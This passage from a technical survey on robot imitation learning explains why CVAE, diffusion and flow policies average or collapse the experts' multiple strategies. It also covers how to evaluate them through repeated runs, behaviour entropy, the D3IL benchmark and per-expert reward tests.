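In the driving illustration, an ideal encoder could give left-hand drivers codes from the negative half of a standard normal distribution and right-hand drivers codes from the positive half. The average over both groups is the prior, so the second part is zero. Each group's density is twice the prior's within its half, so the KL divergence is log 2, which is 0.69 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), or one bit. With *K* equally common modes and *K* equal slices of the prior, the KL divergence is log *K*.

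Datres and colleagues prove that no encoder can do this more cheaply. The mode is a function of the action, and the decoder knows about the demonstrated action only through the code and the state. The code must therefore carry at least as much information as the decoder needs to identify the mode. If the decoder produces the wrong mode, or an invalid action, in a share ρ of cases, the requirement falls to

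$$I(A;Z\mid S)\;\ge\;\log K-H_b(\rho)-\rho\log(K-1),$$

where $H_b(\rho)=-\rho\log\rho-(1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$. With 10% errors, two modes need at least 0.37 nats and four need 0.95.

### When regularisation removes the modes

A CVAE that ignores the code has a KL term of zero and some reconstruction error *C*. The best CVAE can't have a higher total loss than this, so its KL term is at most *C*/β. As β grows, that limit eventually falls below the information that the modes need. For the 10% error target, Datres and colleagues calculate that β must be at most 1.25 on Circle, a navigation task with two modes, and at most 0.365 on Sequential, which has four. The policies failed well before these limits:

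| Task | β | Information about the mode (nats) | Wrong or invalid reconstructions | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.001 | 0.69 | 0% | 77% |
| Circle | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.1% | 96.5% |
| Circle | 0.1 | 0.57 | 5% | 90% |
| Circle | 0.31 | 0.11 | 31% | 17% |
| Circle | 0.62 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Sequential | 0.01 | 1.27 | 4% | 94% |
| Sequential | 0.02 | 0.86 | 22% | 73% |
| Sequential | 0.04 | 0 | 75% | 0% |

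A very small β also hurt performance somewhat. On Circle at β = 0.001, the encoder identified the mode perfectly, but only 77% of runs succeeded, probably because the prior often supplied codes the decoder had never been trained on.

ACT, a robot policy based on a CVAE, uses β = 10 by default, and Datres and colleagues conclude that this setting is likely to keep only one mode. They tested values only up to about 5, and the β above which modes are lost depends on the scale of the reconstruction error, so 10 doesn't transfer exactly between implementations. Checking the KL term during training is more reliable. If it settles below the information required for the target error rate, the run can't reach that rate and needs a smaller β.

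Another remedy is to penalise only the mismatch between the average distribution of codes and the prior. In the driving illustration, the ideal encoder can record the side in the code without incurring this penalty. But matching the average doesn't guarantee that the decoder can use every code drawn from the prior. In one version of this method, 72% of trajectories across the four synthetic tasks were valid when the codes came from the encoder, and 57% when they came from the prior. For the ordinary CVAE, the figures were 65% and 61%.

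The prior may also have to depend on the state. On Push-T with camera images, a policy with this kind of penalty and a fixed normal prior scored close to zero. With a learned prior it scored 0.44, and matching codes and observations jointly raised the score to 0.75. All three versions reconstructed the demonstrations about equally well from the encoder's codes.

### How random noise produces separate actions

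Diffusion and flow policies usually train a network with squared error, the same loss that causes a regression policy to hit the obstacle. They avoid the obstacle because the network also takes random noise as input.

Flow matching, the simpler of the two, pairs each expert action $a_1$ with random noise $a_0$ and draws a straight line between them. At time *t*, between 0 and 1, the point on the line is $x=(1-t)a_0+ta_1$. The network learns to predict the velocity $a_1-a_0$ from *x*, *t* and the state. To produce an action, the policy draws fresh noise and follows the predicted velocities from *t* = 0 to *t* = 1.

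Jia, An and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Policy*, point out that squared error averages these velocities too. Many lines cross at the same *x* and *t*, and the best prediction is their mean. For the driving illustration we can calculate it exactly if we treat the two routes as single positions, −1 and +1, and draw the noise from a standard normal distribution:

$$v(x,t)=\frac{m(x,t)-x}{1-t},\qquad m(x,t)=\tanh\!\left(\frac{t\,x}{(1-t)^2}\right).$$

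Here *m* is the average destination of the lines that pass through *x* at time *t*. At the start, *m* is 0 everywhere, so every point heads for the middle of the obstacle. At *x* = 0.2, *m* rises to 0.38 by *t* = 0.5 and 0.999 by *t* = 0.8. By then the noisy position almost completely determines the side, so averaging does no harm. Positive starting noise leads to the right-hand route and negative noise to the left.

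The policy has to follow the velocities in small steps for this to work. A single step from *t* = 0 takes every starting point to exactly 0:

| Equal steps | Runs that hit the obstacle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 0.01% |

Diffusion policies rely on the same principle. The network is given an expert action mixed with noise and learns, again by minimizing squared error, to predict the noise or the clean action. When there is a lot of noise, the best prediction of the clean action is close to the average of all the experts' actions. As the noise decreases, the prediction approaches the nearest mode.

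If all the noise were fixed, including the fresh noise that some diffusion policies add at every denoising step, a diffusion or flow policy would always return the same action for the same state. The noise determines which strategy the policy follows, so a policy that draws new noise each time it replans can combine parts of different routes.

### What a smooth sampler leaves between the modes

The complete sampling process is a function from noise to actions. In the driving illustration, this function has to rise from −1 to +1 somewhere, and the noise values in between lead into the obstacle. If the function rises by at most *L* for each unit of noise, the interval of noise values that cause a crash is at least 1/*L* wide. An even split requires the crossing to be at zero, in which case at least 38% of runs crash for *L* = 1, about 4% for *L* = 10 and 0.4% for *L* = 100.

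A smooth sampler can avoid most of these crashes by almost never taking one of the routes. With *L* = 1, moving the crossing to a noise value of 3 reduces crashes to 0.6%, but then fewer than 1 run in 4,000 passes on the right. Limited steepness can therefore cause either mode averaging or mode collapse.

Datres and colleagues prove a general version. Let *N* be the number of modes that each receive more than a probability ε, Δ the distance between the modes, and *b* the probability of landing outside all of them. Then

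$$L\,b\;\ge\;(N-1)\,\frac{\Delta}{2}\,\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)\big),$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ⁻¹(ε) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability ε. A sampler that covers more modes must be steeper or produce more invalid actions.

They measured steepness in four navigation tasks by moving gradually from a noise value that led to one mode to a value that led to another. For a flow policy, steepness was 8 times the distance between modes on Circle and 18 times on Sequential, and at least 99% of runs succeeded. On the other two tasks, which have 16 modes, it was 1.7 and 2.6 times that distance. Roughly half the points along the paths in these two tasks gave invalid trajectories, and fewer than half the runs succeeded.

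The pattern fits the theory, but the four tasks also differ in their number of modes, so they can't isolate the effect of steepness. A simpler bound in the paper limits only the number of modes. It is too loose to explain the failures, because it would permit 16 modes, each with a 1% share, at a steepness of 0.03 times the distance.

### Tests on navigation and tissue grasping

In the navigation tests, each policy saw one image and then produced a complete trajectory of 60 actions, with no chance to correct itself. A run succeeded if it avoided the obstacles, ended near a valid endpoint and wasn't suspiciously short:

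| Policy | Circle (2 modes) | Sequential (4) | Corridor (16) | Radial (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CVAE | 96% | 94% | 47% | 48% |
| Diffusion | 100% | 89% | 41% | 44% |
| Flow | 94% | 91% | 44% | 49% |
| Flow that generates latent codes | 100% | 96% | 48% | 46% |

Regression produced a path between the modes every time. The other policies in the table reached at least 94% of the modes in every task, but when there were 16 modes they failed in more than half their runs, which a count of the modes reached would not show.

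The same families of policy then attempted tissue grasping on the surgical robot, where they could correct themselves by replanning after every two actions:

| Policy | Successful runs (of 20) | Grasps in the forbidden region | Entropy of the chosen side (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Flow | 19 | 1 | 1.00 |
| CVAE with a learned prior | 17 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Flow that generates latent codes | 16 | 0 | 0.76 |
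| Average-matching CVAE (MMD) | 13 | 3 | 0.98 |
| Average-matching CVAE (Sinkhorn) | 17 | 2 | 0 |

The last two rows differ in how they measure the mismatch between the codes and the prior. The Sinkhorn version kept only one side and still succeeded in 85% of runs, more than the MMD version, which used both sides almost equally. This supports Ke and colleagues' argument that collapse is often safer than averaging. With 20 runs per policy, though, the difference between 17 and 19 successes could easily be due to chance.

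The flow policy was also slow. In simulation it produced about 6 action sequences per second, compared with 32 for the basic CVAE and 34 for regression.

### What explains success on common benchmarks

These results come from tasks built to have several modes. On common benchmarks, the advantage of generative policies may instead come mainly from computing the action in several supervised steps and from the noise added in training, as *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan and colleagues, 2026), the concurrent work that Datres and colleagues cite, concludes. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pan and colleagues also found that generative policies trained on these benchmarks show little multimodality, and that the same policies learn both modes when the data are dense.

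This doesn't contradict the result on tissue grasping, where regression failed every time, because a benchmark on which one strategy is enough can't show whether representing several is useful. A diffusion policy's higher score on such a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that it represents several strategies.

Datres and colleagues attribute the missing modes to demonstrations that, by their estimate, rarely take different actions in the same state, while Pan and colleagues blame sparse data. The mode estimates don't settle the question, because they too rely on data from nearby states to identify choices that can't be seen in the data from any single state. More demonstrations might add modes if the data are too sparse, but not if the experts choose only one action in each state.

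### Recording several actions for one observation

Chew Chia and colleagues examine the second possibility. Demonstrations are ambiguous when each observation history has only one recorded action. Suppose one driver passes on the left and another, who starts a centimetre away, passes on the right. The drivers may be choosing a side at random, or their choice may depend on that centimetre.

A sufficiently flexible diffusion policy tends towards the second interpretation. A policy that exactly minimizes the training loss reproduces only the stored actions, so at an observation with one stored action it always returns that action. It needn't average there, but it can't produce the actions that other strategies would take.

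They tested this with four equally common intervals of valid actions and three datasets of 1,000 recorded actions each. The first dataset had one action for each of 1,000 observations, the second had 10 actions for each of 100, and the third had 100 actions for each of 10. At a training observation, the policy trained on one action per observation put all its valid actions in one interval, while the policy trained on 100 actions per observation used all four evenly. Drawing 100 samples instead of 10 from the policy trained on one action per observation hardly helped.

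We can see why by comparing the policy π with the stored actions $\hat P$ and the demonstrator $\pi_E$ at one observation. With *W* for the earth mover's distance,

$$W(\pi,\pi_E)\le W(\pi,\hat P)+W(\hat P,\pi_E).$$

A policy that memorises makes the first term on the right small, so its error nearly equals that of the stored sample. One stored action can include only one mode, while ten independent actions from four equally common modes include 3.8 of them on average.

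With 100,000 recorded actions, however, the single-action policy matched the others on the main measures of error and diversity. It no longer reproduced its training actions and had learned to combine information from neighbouring observations. The other policies' advantage was therefore limited to sparse data, which Chew Chia and colleagues believe is typical of robot imitation.

Their remedy, vine sampling, collects several actions from the demonstrator at randomly chosen states along each run. They tested it on a simulated robot that unloads boxes from a truck. The demonstrator was a motion planner that checks possible grasps in random order. The ordinary dataset contained one action sequence for every step, while the vine dataset contained ten for about a tenth of the steps, so both had 370,000 examples.

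The policy trained on vine data came closer to the planner's distribution and helped more when a search procedure simulated ten candidate actions and executed the best one. The ordinary policy performed much worse even with 100 candidates. Adding random noise to the recorded actions during training, or to the ordinary policy's encoded observations when it ran, didn't eliminate the difference. Noise makes a policy's actions more varied without supplying the grasps the planner would have considered.

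Collecting the vine data took about 30 times as much computation. The method also requires a demonstrator that can act repeatedly from exactly the same state. A planner can do this without moving anything, and a simulator can reset after each attempt, but a person who has just pushed a real object can't easily put everything back.

### Using noise only where the experts disagree

Most of a task may offer only one sensible action, even if the demonstrations split at a few points. Jia and colleagues therefore vary the amount of starting noise. Their MARS policy starts each flow from

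$$a_0=(1-w)\,h+w\,\varepsilon,$$

where *h* contains the robot's recent actions and ε is random noise. A second network chooses a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for each component of the action. Near *w* = 0 the policy is almost deterministic and needs few steps, because the recent actions are usually close to the next ones. A larger *w* leaves room for several modes, and the policy then takes more steps.

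Without an extra loss, training would push *w* towards zero, because recent actions are an easier starting point than noise. The extra loss compares demonstrations that have similar recent actions, and pushes *w* up if their next actions vary more than the policy's starting points do.

This test doesn't separate conditional multimodality from other kinds of variation. Two robots with the same recent actions may move differently because the cup is in a different place, which the camera already shows. The average difference also doesn't distinguish two narrow clusters from one wide one. Both errors would usually add unnecessary noise, so they should reduce speed more than coverage.

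Jia and colleagues report that, in four tasks on real robots, MARS had 16.67% higher average success than ordinary flow matching and cut computing time from about 28 to 5 milliseconds per prediction. It also balanced the modes at least as well in most of these tasks. They ran only 10 trials per policy on at least two of the tasks, so the speed gain is more certain than the gain in success. They observed that ordinary flow policies drifted towards one mode when demonstrations were scarce or training went on too long, which fits the memorisation that Chew Chia and colleagues describe.

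### Combining regression with diffusion

Regression learns quickly, which is a reason to add its loss to a generative policy, but the effect depends on which output the loss applies to. Jia and colleagues added an absolute-error loss to a flow policy's action output in a navigation task with four passages. In 100 runs without the extra loss, the policy used the passages 20, 24, 29 and 24 times. With it, the counts were 10, 36, 40 and 4, a shift towards the centre. MARS reduces this loss wherever it uses a lot of noise.

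*Diffusion-2BC* (Machado and Antonelo, 2026) applies the regression loss to a separate output. One image encoder feeds both a diffusion network and an ordinary regression network, and training minimises a weighted sum of their losses. The regression network helps to train the encoder, but the driving program uses only the diffusion network, so the car never executes the averaged actions that the regression network predicts.

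Their first test shows the policy an image of toy shapes and counts any point inside any shape as correct. Regression missed by an average of 4.02, diffusion alone by 0.68 and the combined method by 0.61. This score can detect averaging, because a point between two shapes counts as wrong, but a policy that always chose the same shape would still score perfectly.

The driving results show a larger difference. Machado and Antonelo recorded 34 routes in a simulated town and removed the planned route from the policy's input, so the same view of a junction could precede different turns. These are the average distances at the best checkpoints, in the simulator's units:

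| Policy | Training town | New town |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 125 | 71 |
| Diffusion | 52 | 166 |
| Diffusion with auxiliary regression | 305 | 384 |

In the training town, diffusion alone did worse than regression, so being able to represent several turns wasn't enough to make the policy drive reliably. Adding the auxiliary loss appears to help, but the evidence is limited. Machado and Antonelo trained each policy only twice for this experiment and chose the best of many checkpoints, with five runs at each. They also didn't test how much the weighting of the two losses matters.

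The paper illustrates route choice with pictures of selected runs and leaves measuring it to future work. At the checkpoint with the greatest distance in the new town, most of the combined policy's runs followed the same loop of roads.

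## Testing a fitted policy or reward

### Why held-out error misleads

The usual way to test a model is to measure its prediction error on held-out data, meaning demonstrations that played no part in training. When experts use several strategies, this can rank policies in the wrong order. For the car at the obstacle, with an even split between left and right:

| Policy | Mean squared error | Average log-likelihood | Crashes |
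|---|---|---|---|
| Always drives at 0 | 1.01 | – | 100% |
| Always drives at +1 | 2.01 | – | 0% |
| Samples from the wide Gaussian | 2.02 | −1.42 | 38% |
| Samples from a narrow Gaussian on the right | 2.02 | −99 | almost 0% |
| Copies the experts' mixture exactly | 2.02 | 0.19 | almost 0% |

The policy that always crashes has the lowest squared error. A perfect copy of the experts does no better on squared error than the wide Gaussian, because half the time it picks the side that the held-out driver didn't take. The perfect copy has the highest log-likelihood, but the wide Gaussian still scores far higher on log-likelihood than the narrow one, which hardly ever crashes.

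Held-out error can also mislead when there are no competing routes. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared held-out error with the results of 930 runs on a real arm, which had to pick out a green ball placed with two red ones and drop it in a basket. Among models trained on 200 demonstrations, those with lower error tended to succeed less often (the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90). The diffusion policy with the lowest error in the study succeeded in 3 of 110 runs. The arm never left its rest pose in 96% of those runs. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure because the demonstrators always moved.

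Part of this reversal arose because Cowling scored the policies over different numbers of future steps. But two policies scored over the same 50 steps had nearly equal errors, 4.98 and 5.11, and succeeded in 38% and 73% of runs. Cutting the idle time from the start of the demonstrations raised the diffusion policy's success from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70. During that idle time, the arm sometimes waited and sometimes moved from the same pose, so the policy may have learned only the more common action. The study covers only one task. Also, held-out error was informative about SmolVLA, one of the four kinds of policy, once the arm had started to move.

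Held-out error also covers only states the expert visited. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) acknowledges this about its own policy, whose average steering error of about 0.013 doesn't by itself show that it can drive.

### Repeated runs from the same starts

To find out which strategies a policy uses, an engineer has to run it:

1. Choose starting states, including some where the experts split, and use the same ones for every policy in the comparison.
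2. Run each policy many times from each start, with new random noise every time.
3. Assign each trajectory to a known strategy or to none, using rules written before the test.
4. For each strategy, report its share of all runs, its success rate and its consistency, meaning how many of the runs that begin with the strategy keep to it.

The labels should describe whole trajectories, because separate counts of the delivery van's turns would not reveal its stitching.

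During testing, the policy should also choose actions the same way it will in deployment. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a policy that always executes its mean action may show no variety even if the distribution it learned has not collapsed.

Datres and colleagues count a strategy as covered only if at least one successful run uses it, so a crash can't add to the total. Failed attempts are still worth recording. Suppose a policy tries each side in 50 of 100 runs, succeeding every time on the right but only 10 times on the left. The policy chooses evenly but is bad at going left. If only successful runs are counted, the left has a share of 17%, which looks like partial collapse, a problem that calls for a different remedy.

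On a real robot, conditions can change between tests. *Mulligan* (2026) cites a policy that dropped from 13 successes in 20 runs to none in 8, from identical starts, after an unrelated change to the laboratory. Its experimenters therefore alternate between policies within one session and compare them on the starts where their outcomes differ. If two policies differ on 10 starts and one wins 8, this is still weak evidence, because two equally good policies would split at least that unevenly 11% of the time.

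### How many runs

A strategy with a true share *s* is absent from *n* independent runs with probability (1 − *s*)ⁿ. For a share of 20% and 14 runs, this is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. Rarer strategies need many more runs:

| True share | Runs needed for at most a 5% chance of missing it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If the policy's choice of strategy depends on where it starts, each start needs this many runs. That is only enough to see the strategy once, and estimating its share takes more runs. Even if none of 10 runs shows the strategy, the 95% confidence interval for its share extends to 28%, according to a table in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026). For a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points with 10 runs and 10 points with 100, according to *RoboLab* (2026).

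The success rate of a rare strategy is even harder to measure. If a policy uses a strategy in 20% of its runs, 100 runs include only about 20 attempts at it, and the margin of error on its success rate is about 22 points. Reducing that margin to 10 points would take about 500 runs. Many robot studies use far fewer. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites an example with 20 runs per policy in which, despite an 18-point difference in scores, there was more than a 10% chance that the lower-scoring policy was better.

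### Telling the failures apart

| | Actions where the experts split | Complete runs | A check that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode averaging | Between the experts' actions | Match no known strategy, often from the moment the experts' routes separate | Train on one strategy alone: the failure disappears |
| Mode collapse | Match one group of experts | Usually succeed, but some strategies never appear | Run it many more times: the same strategies stay absent |
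| Stitching | Each matches some expert | Familiar parts in a combination that no expert used | Supply the earlier choice, or fix the strategy for the whole run: the switching stops |
| Compounding error | Close to an expert's | Begin as a known strategy, then drift further and further from it | Restart from a recorded state further along: the actions are good again |

The point where a run first departs from the demonstrations is more informative than the crash itself, because failures with different causes can look alike by the time of the crash. A car that averages two routes soon reaches states that no expert visited, and its errors then compound.

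The check on actions works only where the strategies have diverged, so the tester may have to compare longer sequences or start the car closer to the obstacle. A policy can also fail in two ways at once, for example by dropping one route and drifting off the other.

### Behaviour entropy and the D3IL benchmark

Jia, Blessing and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Diverse Behaviors*, introduced a benchmark called D3IL because most earlier studies had judged variety by eye. People demonstrated five simulated robot tasks, each with a fixed list of valid behaviours that occur about equally often in the data:

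| Task | Behaviours | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding: pass six obstacles | 24 routes | 96 |
| Aligning: push a hollow box into position | 2 (from inside or outside) | 1,000 |
| Pushing: move two blocks to two targets | 4 sequences | 2,000 |
| Sorting: sort six blocks by colour | 20 orders | 1,600 |
| Stacking: stack three blocks | 6 orders | about 1,000 |

If π(β) is the share of a policy's runs that show behaviour β, and *B* is the list of behaviours, the behaviour entropy is

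$$H(\pi)=-\sum_{\beta\in B}\pi(\beta)\,\log_{|B|}\pi(\beta).$$

If the base of the logarithm is the number of behaviours, the result ranges from 0, for a policy that always does the same thing, to 1, for one that uses every behaviour equally often.

A deterministic policy can reach 1 by passing on the left from half the starts and on the right from the others. Jia, Blessing and colleagues therefore also define a conditional version, which computes the entropy for each starting state *s*₀ and averages over the starts:

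$$\frac{1}{S_0}\sum_{s_0}H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_0)\big),$$

where *S*₀ is the number of starts. The deterministic policy now scores 0. This version needs many runs per start, because eight runs can show at most eight of the 20 sorting orders, which limits the score to 0.69 even for a perfectly varied policy.

These are some of the results for policies that receive the positions of the objects:

| Policy | Avoiding: success | Entropy | Aligning: success | Entropy | Pushing: success | Entropy |
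|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with history | 83.3% | 0 | 83.3% | 0 | 85.5% | 0 |
| CVAE with action sequences | 85.1% | 0.224 | 89.1% | 0.025 | 95.1% | 0.070 |
| Behavior Transformer | 74.7% | 0.844 | 64.5% | 0.536 | 72.4% | 0.788 |
| Diffusion with history | 92.7% | 0.898 | 83.9% | 0.664 | 84.7% | 0.862 |

Choosing a policy for Pushing by success rate would favour the CVAE, which almost always does the same thing from a given start. Diffusion's success rate is about 10 percentage points lower, but it uses nearly the full range of behaviours. Jia, Blessing and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies, especially with a transformer network, combine variety and success best. But on the task of sorting six blocks, given the blocks' positions as input, no method succeeded in more than 3% of runs.

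The regression result on Avoiding is less consistent across training runs than it looks. Every test run starts from the same position, so a deterministic policy should either always succeed or always fail. The success rate had a standard deviation of 0.408 across the six training runs, which is what five perfect policies and one complete failure would produce. Regression therefore usually produced a policy that got past the obstacles, even though the data contained 24 routes.

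Entropy doesn't show which behaviours a policy uses. A policy that passes on the left in 80% of runs has the same entropy as one that passes on the right in 80%. High entropy is also the wrong target if the experts favoured some behaviours over others. If 90% of them pass on the right, a policy that splits evenly between left and right has higher entropy than one that matches the experts exactly. In that case it is better to compare the policy's share of each behaviour with the experts' share.

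### Later evaluations with D3IL

In *When One Step Is Enough*, Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues (2026) used the Avoiding task to compare large flow policies when they generate an action in one step and when they use several. They ran each policy 200 times, with the same starting state and sequence of random noise for both settings. With one step, three policies succeeded in at least 99.5% of runs, but each always took the same route. With several steps, they used more routes and succeeded less often. A fourth policy, π0.5, had similar success rates in both settings, but its number of successful routes fell from 19 with several steps to 8 with one.

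In the driving illustration, a single flow step sends every car into the obstacle. The robot in Avoiding makes many decisions one after another, so a small movement to one side probably brings it into states where the average action is valid. The single-step policies would have looked like an improvement if judged by success rate alone.

*Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) uses four D3IL environments and reports two versions of its method, one tuned for success and one for entropy. It also compares the policy's states and completion times with those in the training data. On one part of a task, plain behaviour cloning had competitive entropy but little success, which the paper suggests may be due to random actions.

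### Coverage without success

Coverage, the proportion of strategies that appear in at least one successful run, is an even weaker test than entropy. Suppose a task has 16 strategies and a policy fails in 55% of its runs but spreads its successes evenly across the strategies. In 200 runs, it has about a 95% chance of reaching full coverage. This is why the policies in the 16-mode navigation tests could cover nearly every mode and still fail in most of their runs.

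*Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* multiplies the entropy of the successful runs by the success rate, so random behavior can't earn a high score. The product doesn't show which of the two is low. With two strategies, a policy that chooses evenly and fails half the time scores 0.5, and so does one that always succeeds but takes the same side in 89% of runs. A passenger would much prefer the second policy, so it is safer to report the success rate and each strategy's share of runs separately.

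### Testing a reward for each expert

A reward predicts which option an expert will choose, so a tester can compare its predictions with held-out choices. Averaging over all experts can hide a group that the reward describes badly. In the route illustration with the 80/20 pool, the fitted model gives route A a probability of 68%, M 24% and B 8%:

| | Average log-probability of the chosen route |
|---|---|
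| Drivers on A | −0.38 |
| Drivers on B | −2.50 |
| All drivers | −0.81 |
| Guessing equally among the three routes | −1.10 |

The pooled reward beats guessing overall but is much worse than guessing for the drivers on B. Scoring each driver separately would show this. Holding out some of each driver's trips tests the reward on known drivers, while testing it on new drivers requires holding out all the trips of some drivers.

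### Adding a compromise that nobody demonstrated

The next test is to offer the drivers a new option, such as route C, the compromise that both groups rank second. The tester needs to know how much each group would lose by taking a route other than its favourite. For the 50/50 pool, the losses are:

| Route given to everyone | Matches the driver's own choice | Cost to drivers on A | Cost to drivers on B | Average cost |
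|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 min | 6 min | 3 min |
| B | 50% | 6 min | 0 min | 3 min |
| C | 0% | 1.8 min | 1.2 min | 1.5 min |

A reward that ranks C highest never predicts the drivers' choices correctly, but a planner that follows it gives them half the average loss of one that always takes A or B, if a minute matters equally to everyone. The right test therefore depends on whether the reward will be used to predict choices or to plan routes.

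A driver's first choice doesn't show how much worse the other routes are for that driver. The tester can estimate this by lengthening the preferred route until the driver switches. A driver on A would switch to C once A took 1.8 minutes longer, but would switch to B only once A took 6 minutes longer.

The options should also include a route that is plainly worse than the others. Of the three sets of weights that fit the old choices between A and B equally well, the one that favours slow and dangerous driving gives C the lowest probability, so it would best forecast the drivers' choices among A, B and C. Adding a route that takes 25 minutes with a risk of 5 exposes the mistake, because those weights predict that nearly everyone will take it.

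### When the experts' identities are unknown

A tester who doesn't know which driver made each trip can still divide the held-out trips by route. In the 80/20 pool, this gives the same scores of −0.38 and −2.50, so the tester can conclude that the reward predicts trips on B badly. But the tester can't tell whether those trips all come from a fifth of the drivers, whose trips the reward always predicts badly, or whether everyone takes B on a fifth of their trips, because the pooled choices are identical in both cases.

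A 50/50 pool of routes can come from drivers who each stick to one route or from drivers who choose at random on each trip. The tester can distinguish these cases without knowing the drivers' names if the data show which trips belong to the same person. Suppose five anonymous drivers each make two trips, and each repeats their first route on the second. If they all chose at random on each trip, the chance of this would be 1 in 32, so the drivers probably have lasting preferences or habits. To tell a preference from a habit, the tester would have to change the options, for example by making the usual route slower.

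If the data contain only one trip per person, or don't record which trips were made by the same person, the tester can report which demonstrated strategies the model reproduces and how often it does something that no expert did, but can't conclude that the model serves every expert or that dropping a strategy is harmless. Fitting a mixture of rewards doesn't supply the missing information.
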